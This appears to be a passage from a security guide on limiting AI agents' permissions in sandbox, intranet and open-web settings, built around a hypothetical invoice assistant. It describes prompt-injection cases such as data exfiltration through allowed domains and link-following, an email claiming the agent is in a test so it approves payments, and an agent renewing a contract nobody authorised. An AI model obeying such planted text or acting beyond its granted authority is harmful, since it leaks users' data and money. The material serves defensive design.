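1. Setup scripts install the packages a project needs. They have internet access and can use the project's passwords and keys.
2. The software removes those secrets.
3. The agent starts work, with no internet access unless the operator has allowed it.

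A malicious package could still steal secrets if its installer runs in the first step, but after that step the agent has no secrets to leak. On a user's own computer, Codex by default can write only in the project's folder and temporary folders, its commands have no network access, and its web searches use a stored index.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* illustrates the risk of giving an agent internet access. A user asks Codex to fix a bug, and the bug report contains an instruction to run a script that sends the description of the latest code change to a stranger's server. An operator whose agent needs some access can limit it to certain domains and to the types of request meant for reading.

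Lists of allowed domains have failed several times, as Willison documents:

- Claude Cowork could contact Anthropic's own servers. Researchers planted instructions that included their own access key, and the agent uploaded the user's files to their Anthropic account.
- Google's coding tool Antigravity allowed a site on which anyone can create an address and watch the data that arrives there.
- Salesforce's list contained a domain that had expired. The researchers behind ForcedLeak bought it and received the customer data.

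An allowed domain is therefore safe only if no attacker can collect data there. Codex's preset list for programmers includes GitHub, where anyone can open an account, so the same kind of upload might work there unless the operator also blocks write requests.

An agent that is banned from writing new addresses can still leak data through its choice of which existing links to open. Claude's page-reading tool could open an address only if the user had typed it, a search had returned it or a page it had already read linked to it. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following links. Each choice among 26 links reveals up to about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26). Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in the pages it reads.

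### Limiting sites and actions in a browser

A browser agent often works on the open web with the user's logins, which gives it all three of Meta's properties. Browsers normally keep sites separate, so that a malicious page can't read a bank's page in another tab. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined seven browsers with built-in or added agents. In several, an attacker who hijacked the agent could use it to get past this separation, which was then only as strong as the agent's resistance to injections. They demonstrated a complete theft on Atlas and found the preconditions for one in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet.

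Google's remedy is to limit each task to relevant sites. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. Before the agent opens a new site, a separate model that sees no web content decides whether the task calls for it. Ordinary code also limits the URLs the agent generates to known public ones. The first version had only the list of sites where the agent may click and type, which may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner still found the preconditions for an attack a month or two later.

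Chrome's agent asks the user before it visits banking or medical sites, signs in with a saved password, makes a payment or sends a message. For companies, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes extending an employee's limits to the agent, so if the employee may not export certain data, the agent may not either.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists actions that Claude may not take under any setting, including purchases and permanent deletions. The invoice assistant could therefore use this tool to prepare a payment but not to make it. Users can choose manual approval, auto mode or no approvals. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts and, for organisations with sensitive data, a short list of allowed sites. The tool is off by default for organisations that have turned on Anthropic's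 settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. After an administrator turns it on, it cannot open any site until the administrator allows some.

ChatGPT's agent has similar protections. It asks before high-impact actions, and on certain sites OpenAI requires the user to watch it work.

### One hijacking a year

How strict these limits should be depends on the expected loss, *h* × *s* × *d*. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 random web pages a day, 8 in a million contain an injection, and 3.7% of injections work, as in July's browser test of Opus 5 without safeguards. The expected number of hijackings is

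10,000 × 0.000008 × 0.037 ≈ 0.003 per day

or about one a year. This is probably too high, because professionals wrote the attacks in the browser test and most injections on public pages are crude. Most are also fairly harmless. At the rates found in the crawl, one that was destructive or tried to extract secrets would succeed at most about once in 60 years.

Now suppose a thief knows the invoice assistant's email address. Then *h* is 1 for every email that gets past the spam filter. At the same 3.7%, the expected number of hijackings reaches one after 27 emails. The agent on the open web would have to read about 3.4 million random pages to reach that number.

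The 3.7% is just as uncertain here, because success rates vary widely with the scenario, the safeguards and the attacker. But even if only one email in a thousand works, a thief who emails 1,000 companies can expect to hijack one assistant.

An operator can't know *h* or *s* for a deliberate attacker, but can limit *d*. David C recommends the cautious approach of assuming that the attacker controls the agent's tools and looking at the worst case. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) calls this the "maximum completed effect", the worst outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

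If the invoice assistant can send $500,000 to any account, an email with even a 0.1% chance of success is worth $500 to the thief. If ordinary code allows payments only to accounts on file, up to $5,000 a day in total, the worst result is that the company overpays a real supplier by up to that amount. The limit has to cover the day's total because a hijacked agent could make many small payments. These restrictions may also reduce *h*, because they leave the thief little to gain.

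The same reasoning justifies giving an agent more freedom when an attack on it could do little damage. A research agent with no logins or private data can read 10,000 pages a day without anyone's approval, as long as people remember that its report may be wrong.

### When a task moves between settings

A task can begin on the intranet and continue on the open web. Meta allows an agent to change its configuration during a session if the change breaks the path from untrusted text to private data to an outside effect. In its example, an agent first browses the web without access to internal systems. It then gains that access but loses the ability to communicate, and it cannot switch back.

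When an agent that starts on the intranet opens a public page, its conversation already contains company data, so cutting off its access to company systems won't protect that data. Instead, the software should remove the agent's ability to send data out or take consequential actions before the page's text reaches the model. Closing the page doesn't make it safe to restore these abilities, because the text stays in the conversation and may have influenced any notes the agent has written since.

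Losing privileges for the rest of a task is expensive, and a similar rule halved an ordinary agent's utility in the FIDES tests. It's better to keep the page out of the main conversation. Suppose the supplier's invoice is in euros and the assistant needs today's exchange rate:

1. The main session requests the rate in a fixed format that contains no company data.
2. Software starts a second session with no logins or private data, which opens the public page.
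3. The second session returns a single number.
4. Ordinary code checks that the number is within, say, 2% of yesterday's rate.
5. The main session uses the number and keeps its privileges, because it never received the page.

A planted instruction on that page could change a $4,200 payment by about $84. If the main session must read a page in full, perhaps because the supplier explained a disputed charge there, the assistant can still draft a reply. A person, or a fresh session that receives only checked values, then makes the payment.

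Removing a tool from the model's list may not be enough to cut off access. OpenAI points out that ending a task doesn't necessarily cancel an access token that another service already has, so the software has to revoke the token as well.

A task can also require more permission than the agent was given, even without an attacker. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent finds that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can continue its work. The vendor and the amount may be within its limits, but nobody authorised it to sign a contract. OpenAI recommends that the agent pause and ask, and that any extra permission be temporary. The Frontier Model Forum sees promise in permissions that expire after each task but considers the approach unresolved, partly because many people want agents for recurring jobs such as updating a calendar every day.

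### When someone is wrong about the setting

An operator may think an agent is in a sandbox when it isn't. OpenAI warns that the program connecting a model to its tools doesn't isolate anything by itself. GitHub limits its coding agent's network access with a firewall, but the firewall covers only programs that the agent starts from its command line, not separately connected tool servers or the setup steps. An operator who sees "firewall on" could easily assume it covers more. The safest way to check whether an agent is isolated is to try to reach an outside server by every route the agent has.

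The agent can also be wrong about which environment it is in. Suppose an email tells the invoice assistant that it is only in a test, that the bank is simulated and that it should approve every payment. If the assistant is 99% sure this is true and pays $50,000 to an unknown account, the expected loss is still $500. If it really is in a test, taking the usual care does almost no harm.

It's better if safety doesn't depend on whether the assistant believes it is in a test. During a test, the operator can give it a key that works only at the simulated bank. In real use, the payment software enforces the same limits whatever the assistant believes. This also helps when the operator tells the assistant in good faith that it is in a test but has left a real bank key in the container. Willison similarly advises giving coding agents keys for non-production accounts with strict spending limits.

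### Settings for the invoice assistant

The table below assumes the company tests the assistant in a sandbox with a simulated bank, uses it on the intranet to pay real invoices, and gives it a separate session for looking up public information. E marks entries supported by a documented attack or a measured result, and J marks entries based on judgement.

Documented attacks through emails, web forms and GitHub support labeling those sources as untrusted, and the leaks through allowed domains support the network limits. The AutoDojo banking tests support the rule about the account on file. Anthropic's experiment supports asking people rarely, but it didn't test whether they make good decisions about the exceptions.

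The logging entries adapt OpenAI's minimum list, which includes who started the task, what the agent did and who approved it. Codex doesn't export its activity records to a company's monitoring systems by default, so operators may have to turn logging on.

| | Sandbox | Intranet | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default labels | Copied emails, packages and tool descriptions untrusted (E) | Emails, attachments and form entries untrusted (E); supplier file trusted if only finance staff can edit it (J) | All page content untrusted (E) |
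| Permitted actions | Anything inside the container, including simulated payments (J) | Payments to the account on file (E), up to a daily limit (J) | Reading without logins (E); returning numbers or fixed choices to the main session (E) |
| Network access | None (E) | Company systems, mail server and bank only (E) | Public pages, with no company data in the session (E) |
| Approvals | None during a run; human review before anyone uses the results (J) | None for routine payments (E); a call to the supplier's known number before any change of account (J) | None for reading; human approval before any login or form (J) |
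| Logging | All inputs and actions, if the test data are invented (J) | Who asked, each action and its recipient, the origin of the account number, and any approval (J) | Pages opened and values returned (J) |
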